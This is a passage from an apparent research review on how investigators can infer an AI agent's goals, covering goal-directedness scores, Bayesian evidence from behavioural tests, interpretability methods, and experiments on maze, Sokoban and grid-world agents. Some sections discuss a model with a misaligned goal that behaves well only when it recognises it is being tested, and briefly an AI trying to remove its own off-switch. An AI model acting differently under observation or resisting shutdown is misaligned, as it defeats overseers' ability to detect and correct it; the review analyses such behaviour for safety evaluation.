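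Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best predictor is an imagined agent that also does so 90% of the time. With logarithms to base 2, the predictor's average score is

$$0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$$

A coin toss would score $\log_2 \frac{1}{2} = -1$, so the difference is about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that moved at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues use 80% in their example, which gives a score of about 0.28 bits.

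A mouse that moved away from the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.53 bits, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that the formula could give such an agent a negative score, but they leave the sign out for simplicity. A low score is also ambiguous. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese.

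The score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. If the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for "wanting" to do just that. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it writes. Conversely, an agent may score low because it is pursuing something nobody thought to measure. In mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner get the same score as goals.

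They tested the measure in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have succeeded by accident. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, and a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the goal it had been given.

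An agent can also score low because it isn't good enough at the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate inability from unwillingness. They compare an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full capability} - \text{random performance}}$$

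A clumsy agent that does its best scores 1, and a skilled one that acts at random scores 0.

The researchers estimated the model's full capability by splitting a task into parts and testing the model on each part alone. In one task, the model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. Its measuring tool had random errors, but it could measure each block any number of times. The researchers first asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always used the two blocks that seemed tallest.

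All eight models tested in March and April 2025 took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

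The method assumes a model understands how the parts of the task fit together and tries at least as hard on a short task as on a long one. It also measures only how hard the model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly. A model that skips measurements might therefore be working hard toward a different goal.

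Developers can also study how behaviour changed during training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses a language model to compare answers from successive saved versions of a model and propose plain-English objectives, such as conciseness. The method then keeps the objectives that best account for the reward the model received. These consistently captured over 90% of the reward's behaviour, and in one case they showed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts. This could give an investigator good candidates for the model's goal, including some that nobody had thought of. But the method requires the saved versions and the reward signal, and it describes what training rewarded, which may differ from the goal the model learned.

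### An update on the maze agent

A test can distinguish between two possible goals only if they predict different behaviour. Suppose a newly trained mouse is equally likely to be seeking the cheese or the corner, and makes the wrong move 10% of the time in either case. In a training maze, where the cheese is in the corner, the mouse has a 90% chance of going there whichever it seeks. Seeing it go there therefore leaves the odds at 1 to 1, however many such mazes are run.

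Now put the cheese and the corner on different branches. If the mouse takes the cheese branch, it has done something that has a 90% chance under the cheese claim and a 10% chance under the corner claim, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of cheese. Three such results in a row give

$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.1^3} = 9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$$

or 729 to 1. Three good tests are worth more than any number of uninformative ones.

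The calculation compares only the claims someone has put into it. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a misaligned goal could still behave well when that served its purposes. Under the claim "corner, except when tested", the mouse seeks the corner in ordinary use but goes to the cheese whenever it recognises a test. Like the plain cheese claim, this gives a 90% chance of the cheese branch in each of the three mazes. The tests therefore don't change the odds between these two claims, even though the plain corner claim has fallen to 729 to 1 against.

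Even disguised tests may provide evidence only slowly. If a deceptive mouse recognised 80% of tests and went for the corner in the rest, an investigator watching a mouse that really sought cheese would need about 80 mazes on average to reach 729 to 1 against the claim that the mouse is deceptive. If a deceptive mouse recognised 99%, the investigator would need about 19,000.

Many silly claims, such as "corner, but only on Tuesdays", fit the same test results. Investigators dismiss them because they have no reason to expect them. "Corner, except when tested" is nearly as far-fetched for a maze network, whose only input is the maze. It is more plausible for a language model, because current models can often distinguish tests from real use and training rewards behaviour that graders can see. The test results don't change how plausible the claim is, so investigators have to judge that on other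 grounds.

Behavioural testing is still worth doing, and black-box tools have done well in audits of models with planted goals. Behaviour can also expose a model that acts differently in tests. If the mouse takes the corner branch once when it does not think anyone is testing it, the odds shift by 9 to 1 towards the deceptive claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* calls catching a system red-handed the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. But in real use, the harm may already have happened by then. To tell the two claims apart beforehand, an investigator needs evidence that differs between them even while the mouse is going to the cheese. Examples are whether the mouse represents the maze as a test and whether altering that representation sends it to the corner.

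## How much internal detail a goal claim needs

An investigator who wants to know whether the mouse seeks the cheese, or only goes to it during tests, has to look inside its network. Nobody knows what all of the network's parameters do, but some claims about goals require understanding very few of them. Showing that a network has one particular goal requires understanding much less of the network than showing that it has no harmful goals.

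### Four levels of evidence

The weakest internal evidence for a goal is that information about it is decodable. Suppose that a probe can find the cheese's location in the mouse's activations. We would expect this if the mouse wanted the cheese, but it could also happen if the mouse avoided the cheese or ignored it. The network's input is a picture of the maze, so the location is there from the start. Let $X$ be the picture, $C$ the location of the cheese and $A$ the activations that the network computes from the picture. Then

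$$I(C;A) \le I(C;X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The activations can't contain more information about the cheese than the picture does. A successful probe shows only that the activations keep some of this information in a form a simple classifier can read.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give examples of decodable information that goes unused. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to tell what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it. Language models can encode grammatical properties of a text even when their training task doesn't require them.

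At the next level, changing the information changes the model's choices as predicted. If an investigator makes the network represent the cheese on the left branch and the mouse goes left, the network is using that representation to choose. A mouse that avoided cheese would go right. The investigator should predict what will stay the same as well as what will change, because interfering with a network can alter its behaviour through side effects. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a region of the zebra finch's brain involved in song. Suddenly silencing the region disrupted singing at once by disturbing other circuits further along, but birds that lost the region permanently soon recovered. Conversely, when researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, later parts of the model can partly compensate, so a goal might survive the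 removal of a representation that the model normally uses to pursue it.

Even an edit that has exactly the predicted effect doesn't show why the mouse goes to the cheese. The cheese could be a subgoal, like the keys that an agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiments needed to open chests. At the third level, an investigator understands the process that compares possible outcomes with the goal, including what it computes for each branch and what that result depends on. The investigator can then predict choices in untested situations.

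Understanding such a process means finding how its parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse moves, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold copies, or each might need the other. When researchers silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse was due to move. Either side could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Similarly, if a neural network held two copies of a goal, someone who disabled only one could wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

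The highest level is a search complete enough to rule out any other goal. An investigator could fully understand how a mouse seeks cheese and still miss a different part of the network that takes over in mazes it recognises as real. Ruling that out requires examining everything that could contain another goal, using tools that would detect one if it were there.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

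Showing that a model has no harmful goal is harder than showing that a goal is present, because the investigator has to have missed nothing, rather than find one goal and test it well. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, thinks that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but that rigorously proving the absence of deception inside a model seems incredibly hard because they could have missed it (*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, 2025).

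A more modest aim, discussed in Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda, is to detect 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. If a tool has a 90% chance of detecting a concept each time the model uses it, and its misses are independent, checking two uses reduces the chance of missing the concept to 1%. But repeated checks don't help with the 10% of concepts that the tool can't detect at all.

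Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful goal, that the tools can see 90% of such goals, and that they never raise a false alarm. If a long search finds nothing, the chance that the model has a harmful goal is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%$$

That is a large improvement, but more searching with the same tools won't reduce the risk further, because all of the remaining risk comes from goals those tools can't detect. Investigators would need tools that miss different things. They would also have little to experiment on after a search that finds nothing, because they need a suspected goal to alter before they can test how it affects the model's behavior.

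Current tools leave a lot unexplained. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A harmful goal could be in the part that the reconstruction left out. The features a search can find also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text often have no good feature for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on chats do. An investigator who used only an autoencoder trained on general text might conclude that the model doesn't represent refusal.

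Narrower claims of absence are more realistic. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if researchers could identify all of a network's components, even basic descriptions might be enough to show that none of them relates to bioweapons. Raising an alarm requires even less detail. A detector could catch a model that is deceiving someone even if it couldn't distinguish that model from one that merely recognises deception in a story, though it would often raise false alarms.

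### Looking for whatever plays the role of a goal

The top-down approach is to look for a model's goals without explaining the rest of the network. In 2023, Paul Colognese and Arun Jose proposed a programme of this kind called high-level interpretability. They define an internal objective by its role, as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to a target outcome. In a thermostat, this criterion is the number that represents the ideal temperature, and in a chess engine it is the function that scores positions.

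This definition suggests what an objective must look like inside a network. An agent can't tell good actions from bad ones without some information about its target. In a maze it has never seen, it also needs information about the current situation, such as where the cheese is. It will probably store this as a compressed summary instead of raw pixels. An AI trying to remove its own off-switch would similarly need to represent where the switch is and how people guard it. An investigator can therefore search a network for anything that closely tracks a possible target and that the action-selection mechanism uses.

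One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't assume every network stores its goal in the same place or form, so it allows for different mechanisms doing the same job. It should also give some warning, since an agent must have a goal before it can carry out a plan to achieve it. Sharkey and colleagues mostly discuss other approaches, but they cite Colognese and Jose's work in arguing that understanding a system's goals should help people predict its behaviour in many contexts.

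The description also fits things other than objectives. An agent's beliefs about walls also affect its choices, and a network that avoids cheese tracks the cheese as closely as one that seeks it. Colognese and Jose had no way to locate the action-selection mechanism, and in early experiments on maze networks they assumed it was in the middle or later layers. They consider their list of properties too weak to distinguish objectives from everything else that action selection uses.

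John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, makes a stronger assumption about how a network is organised. He expects capable AI systems to develop a general-purpose search process that can take many different goals and return a plan for each. If such a system also has an internal concept of what its users want, people could find the search process and connect it to that concept, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

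The proposal aims to change a system's goal, but it would also make the goal much easier to infer. An investigator would need to find the search process and read the goal it was using, but could leave the rest of the network unexplained. Even then, translating the goal into words might be hard. Wentworth expects specifying a new goal to be more like writing in the AI's internal language than picking one concept from a list. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) warns that the concepts people care about could be very fuzzy inside the network, even if they are there.

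### Starting from the parts

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying a network. The first is to propose a role and look for components that fill it, as Colognese and Jose do. The second, which the review calls reverse engineering, is to break the network into components, describe what each one does and test the descriptions.

The main argument for reverse engineering is that networks may not work the way people expect. A small transformer trained to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, learned a method based on Fourier transforms. The researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and a probe for carrying digits would not have found it. Some image models recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others have identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A search for human concepts could miss a goal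 that a model represents in similarly unfamiliar terms.

Someone who has already decided to look for a goal in a model's activations can easily find one that isn't there. People can often think of a plausible meaning for an arbitrary direction in a network's activations. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, people gave very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which set of texts they saw.

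Researchers don't yet know how to break a network into the right components. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the problems with sparse autoencoders have led many researchers to look for something better. Even a complete list of a network's components might not be enough to explain its behaviour. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

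Interpretability researchers disagree about which approach to pursue. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that its team had moved from full reverse engineering to working directly on practical problems. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and using more complex ones only if those fail. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replies that the older programme is still viable, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

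For goal claims, much of this disagreement depends on what the investigator wants to show. The pragmatic approach suits testing for a particular suspected goal, but showing that a model has no harmful goals requires something much closer to the ambitious approach.

### Three levels of description

He and colleagues take a middle position, based on the neuroscientist David Marr's argument that people should study an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes what the system does, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a cash register adds numbers. It might add them in decimal or binary, and its parts could be gears or silicon chips.

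For the mouse, "it gets to the cheese" is a computational description. One algorithm for doing this traces a path back from the cheese through the open squares. Another takes whichever branch brings the mouse closer to the cheese in straight-line distance. The two algorithms make the same choice in many mazes, but they choose differently when a wall separates the mouse from nearby cheese. The implementation is the activations and weights that carry out one of these algorithms.

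Each level narrows the possibilities at the others. If the mouse can find cheese behind a long wall, the straight-line rule can't be its whole algorithm. If the network has too few layers to trace a path across the whole maze, that rules out some algorithms too. An investigator can therefore stop looking at the implementation once all the remaining algorithms lead to the same choices in every situation the goal claim covers.

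He et al. apply the framework to deception. A researcher would first define deception and find out when a model deceives, then ask how the model represents the truth and its intention to deceive, and finally look for the parts of the model responsible. He et al. think interpretability research has concentrated on the parts and relatively neglected the definition. An investigator who makes the same mistake with goals could describe a mechanism in detail without clearly knowing which outcome it serves.

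The levels don't have sharp boundaries. We could say that an image model's task is to recognise objects and its method is to use texture, or that its task is to recognise objects by their texture. He and colleagues think researchers could reasonably choose either description.

### Does a network keep its goal in one place?

The top-down approach needs the least detail if capable models contain a general search process that reads its goal from one place. People seem to have something similar, which is one reason to expect this in models. Wentworth gives the example of someone whose job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and resolving neighbours' complaints about a party. This person didn't need a new brain mechanism for each task. Language models also do many tasks that their developers never specifically planned for.

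In the comments on Wentworth's post, one critic objected that search is too slow. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is choosing which plans to consider, and changing the search's goal might not change how the model chooses them. Wentworth replied that good shortcuts often depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination.

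Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win. If its goal were instead to collect as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be useless, and its tables of solved endgames would probably need recomputing. In a network built like this, the goal is partly in the search and partly in the shortcuts. If an investigator changed only the search's goal, the network would pursue the new goal badly or continue to favour moves that served the old one.

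Even when a model has a general search process, reading its current goal might be misleading, because that goal may only be a subgoal. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same process can handle both. An investigator who looked at the wrong moment might conclude that the driver's final destination was Sacramento. Wentworth therefore wants to change only the outermost search, the one that calls all the others. In a language model, that search might get its goal from the user's prompt. The learned goal would then be in whatever decides which requests the model accepts and what it does when there are none.

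Wentworth also thinks that most people act largely from habit and seldom use their general search process. If the same is true of language models, finding the search's goal would explain only some of what they do. *Searching for Search* (2022) raises the more basic problem that researchers don't clearly know what search would look like inside a network.

The behaviour of small agents doesn't establish whether they have a separable goal. Mini and colleagues' mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, which could come from a shortcut within a search or from a simple attraction to nearby cheese. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested picked up useless keys on its way to the goal square, so its choices didn't depend only on the goal in its prompt. Neither result rules out such a goal, but nobody should assume that a network has one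 without testing for it.

### If goals are spread over many rules

A mouse might instead have many rules that apply in different contexts. It could go up at one kind of fork, right at another, and toward anything yellow nearby. Together, these rules might take it to the cheese in every training maze, even though no part of the network represents getting to the cheese as a goal.

The difference between a single separable goal and many rules would show up in experiments. With a single goal, one edit should redirect the mouse in many kinds of maze, and it should immediately find good routes to the new target. With many rules, the same edit would work in some mazes and fail in others, and a probe that predicted the mouse's choices in open mazes might be useless in narrow ones. In an unfamiliar maze, the mouse might approach the cheese and then turn away as a different rule took over. A failed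 edit wouldn't rule out a single goal, because the network could have a second copy of it. An investigator would have to disable the copies together, as the researchers did with the two sides of the mouse's brain.

There is some evidence that explanations of networks can be this local. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of circuits, the groups of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. In that study, a circuit could approximate a model's average performance on a task well but its performance on individual examples poorly. An explanation of a goal might have the same weakness, and the cases it gets wrong could be the ones that matter most.

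Suppose that one harmful rule applies in 1% of situations. In 100 randomly chosen tests, the chance of never triggering it is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

With 300 tests, the chance is about 5%. This assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will encounter. Researchers can draw such a sample of computer-generated mazes, but not of everything people will ask a language model.

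Goal claims could still be useful for such a system if they specified the contexts where they hold. On Dennett's view, a mouse guided by many rules wants the cheese if describing it that way predicts its movements well. Someone who thinks of goals as internal causes might say the mouse has many small goals, or none. The rules might also have some structure. Hu and colleagues cite research on language models in which the algorithm for a task stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. A goal could be stable in the same way, and an investigator who studied one component at a time might miss it.

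### Matching the evidence to the claim

The table gives the least evidence needed to justify each kind of claim. Behaviour alone can rule out a goal, as it did when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Current methods cannot justify the last claim for large language models.

| Claim | Example | Least sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed goal doesn't explain the system's choices | The agent isn't trying to get the coin | Behaviour in situations where rival goals lead to different choices, with a check that the agent can recognise and reach the coin |
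| The network has information that a goal would need | The network tracks the cheese | A probe that works on new mazes and does better than the same probe on an untrained network |
| A goal drives choices in named contexts | In mazes like those in training, the mouse seeks the cheese | Behaviour that fits the claim, plus edits that change the choices as predicted while control edits don't |
| The system will pursue the goal in unfamiliar contexts | The mouse will seek the cheese in mazes unlike any it has seen | An understanding of how the network compares outcomes and of what could make it stop using that process |
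| A particular harmful goal is absent in named contexts | The chat model isn't trying to please its grader when it writes recipes | A search in those contexts with tools that reliably find the same goal in models known to have it |
| No harmful goal is present | The chat model has no harmful goal in any situation | A search that covers every mechanism able to influence choices, in every relevant context, with almost nothing left unexplained |

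## Looking for goals inside small agents

Small game-playing agents are the easiest systems to search for goals because researchers know the training task, can generate thousands of new levels, and can often examine every channel in the network. So far they have mostly found information about where a target is and how to reach it, and much less about what makes something a target for the agent.

### Editing the cheese in a maze network

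Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through their maze network, where the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 channels, they found high values at the cheese's location, and these values moved when the cheese did.

To find out whether the network used these channels, they tried activation patching. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a run on a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, patching changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choices mainly through the cheese's location, though they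 also carry something else that has a small effect.

The researchers then removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to every square in turn. They scored each attempt by the typical probability of each move along the direct route, so a score of 1 would mean the mouse was certain to go straight there. In 13-by-13 mazes, raising one activation in a single channel gave an average score of 0.647, and raising one in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, which suggests the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

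These edits are good evidence that the network uses its representation of the cheese's location to choose moves, and that the mouse approaches that location. But they may have changed only what the network perceives. Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. In most of the mazes they looked at closely, the mouse behaved just as if they had deleted the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect, although a vector for how strongly cheese attracts the mouse should have made the mouse seek it more. The vector seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular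 location.

The researchers made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version that had an open path to the far top right. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority the corner has. This is the closest they came to editing a goal, but the two mazes differed in whether there was a path to the corner, so the vector could also be about perception.

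The researchers also did not find what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner. Using three distances measured in the maze, they could correctly predict whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. Something in the network must determine the outcome in the remaining cases, but it could be anything from a comparison of two goals to a collection of local habits.

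Colognese and Jose, who proposed high-level interpretability, tried probes on the same family of networks. In the middle and later layers, their probes located the cheese better in a cheese-seeking network than in a corner-seeking or untrained one. When the maze also contained a red gem, which was irrelevant to the cheese-seeking network's goal, the probes located the gem only about as well as they did in the untrained network. So a network may keep information about what it seeks and lose much of the rest. The method failed completely for the top-right corner, though, because the probes could locate it in every network, whether or not the network went there.

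### Retraining on a different reward

Jose also tried to find a goal in a network's weights. The idea was to train a network on one reward until it had little left to learn about its environment, then train it on an unrelated reward in the same environment. The second round of training should mainly change the network's goal, so comparing the weights before and after that round would show where the goal was.

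This didn't work. The method assumes that the network works out each move from its knowledge and its goal, so that a new goal is enough to produce new behaviour. If the weights instead store learned responses to particular situations, the second round of training has to change those too. Jose concluded that the assumption was probably false. Training might also have changed which parts of the environment the network represented in detail, and any change in the goal would be hard to separate from these other changes.

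Jose then tried reversing the change. Let $\theta_A$ be the weights after the first round and $\theta_B$ the weights after the second. The reversed network has the weights

$$\theta^* = \theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A)$$

If adding the difference made the network seek the second reward, subtracting it might make the network avoid that reward. Subtracting it would also damage the network's skills, so Jose briefly retrained the network on the first reward to repair them. The repaired network showed no visible tendency to avoid the second reward.

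This assumed that reversing a change in the weights reverses its effect on the goal, which is not generally true of neural networks. Suppose a network's attraction to an object is the product of two weights, both close to 0, and training raises both to 1, so the attraction rises to 1. Subtracting the same change from the original weights takes both to about −1, but their product is still about 1, so the attraction is about as strong as it was after training.

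As an improvement, Jose suggested retraining copies of the network on many unrelated rewards and combining the changes, in the hope that changes unrelated to the goal would cancel out. At best, this would show which weights hold the goal, but not what the goal is, because each copy would have learned a different one.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In a 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso explained why a network that plays Sokoban is a good place to look for goals. In 2019, DeepMind trained networks that solved more levels when they had extra time to process the first screen before moving, which suggests that they improve a plan step by step. Garriga-Alonso guessed that such a network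 contains candidate plans and evaluations of how well each serves the network's objective, and that probes could read both.

Researchers first found plans in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, where a representation predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). They also noticed that the agent sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

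In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their agent was a three-layer network that ran its layers three times before each move and had no built-in model of the box-pushing game it played. They trained one probe to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or that it never would. Another probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or that it never would. The probes were given only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but did far better than probes given the same square of the actual board.

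Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and change when they ran into a wall. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes more accurately predicted what it later did. The examples of the agent rejecting bad routes are suggestive, but the researchers describe this evidence as qualitative.

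To test whether the agent acted on its plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the probe's direction for movement along the long route to the activations for that route's first square. The edits were meant to change the agent's own path in one set of 200 levels and where it pushed a box in another 200. For comparison, they repeated the edits with directions from untrained probes. The table shows the share of levels that the agent solved by the long route.

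| Layer edited | Agent's walk | Agent's walk, untrained probe | Box's path | Box's path, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied greatly among the untrained probes, but the trained probes did better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the decoded plan drives the agent's actions. An edit counted as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so every successful edit changed the agent's plan (its route) but not its goal (its destination).

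### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm. They looked at all 96 channels in the network's three layers and found that 59 directly represented future moves, so probes were unnecessary. A high value at some square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

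The network starts a path next to each box and each target, then extends it one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so the network can try another. If two paths leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. The researchers found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately. They also used what they had learned to strengthen the weights that extend paths, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones.

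The values in these channels work somewhat like the evaluations that Garriga-Alonso predicted, since they determine which path the network selects. But they don't match the reward the network was trained on. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step, so longer paths should have lower values, yet the values don't depend on length. The network normally selects short paths because they need fewer extensions and so connect sooner.

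This suggested that the network might pick whichever path connects first, rather than the shortest path. In ordinary levels, the two explanations nearly always predict the same choice. To separate them, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished paths into the network's activations, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. Someone who only watched the agent play would have had little reason to think of this test and no way to run it.

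This study comes closer than the others of small agents to explaining how an agent compares outcomes. The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. But they don't know how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, and moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan for no apparent reason. They also hope their work will lead to research on identifying a model's goal, which implies that they don't think they have finished identifying this one's.

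In their account, the weights that start a path at each target are the closest thing to a goal. In the version of the game they used, targets are red squares, and the agent earns points both for putting a box on a target and for finishing the level. The network's plans would look the same in any normal level whether it was trying to cover targets, cover anything red or finish levels. One test would be to change the weights so that paths start at another kind of square, and see whether the agent pushes boxes there.

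### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues applied similar methods to a much larger network, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model read a text map of a grid, reasoned in writing, and gave one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from no internal walls to a full maze. The model's moves got worse as the grids became larger and the walls denser. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that the model merely had a habit of moving in certain directions.

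The agent also handled subgoals well. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal square in every run. When the door was removed, it still took detours for the useless key in some runs. When one of two equally short routes passed a key, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key, so its attraction to keys may have slightly lowered its success rate.

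To find out what the model represented about the grid, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or was outside the grid. Applying the probe to every square produced a map. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of that size. The activations therefore contain information about the grid's layout, but not in a simple form. A more powerful probe can also compute more of the map itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the model had already built one.

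The decoded maps were blurry. They almost always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but they often marked its neighbours too. Even on the largest grids, the probe's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. The maps were much less reliable for walls. After the model finished reasoning, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because the model had shifted from representing the grid to choosing a move.

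### Were the mistakes sensible?

Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, about 58% of the model's mistakes were good moves on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls but 37.4% in full mazes, where the decoded map failed to explain most of the mistakes.

The reverse comparison weakens the researchers' case that many of these mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid. On 7-by-7 grids, 2.7% of moves were mistakes on the real grid, and 48.3% of those were correct on the decoded map. But 9.9% of moves were mistakes on the decoded map, and 86.6% of those were correct on the real grid. So in every 1,000 moves, the map explained about 13 mistakes and made about 86 correct moves look like mistakes. On 15-by-15 grids, it explained about 128 mistakes and made about 131 correct moves look like mistakes.

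If the decoded map exactly matched the model's internal map, it should explain the model's good moves as well as its bad ones. On small grids, the model clearly had better information than the probe could extract. On large grids, the decoded map explained the model's moves about as well as the real grid did. This is consistent with the model's internal map being less accurate on large grids, but it doesn't show that the probe recovered that map.

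### Decoding the next ten moves

The same study tried to decode the model's plan. The decoder, a small transformer, received activations from three tokens and had to output the next ten moves at once. If it had produced them one by one, it could have used its earlier guesses to continue a route sensibly, even if the activations contained no plan. The researchers tested decoders with one, two and four layers, and the largest wasn't consistently the best, which suggests that the decoder wasn't simply solving the grid itself.

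The two-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly more often from the activations before reasoning, at 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the next move clearer in the activations but reduces the information about the rest of the route.

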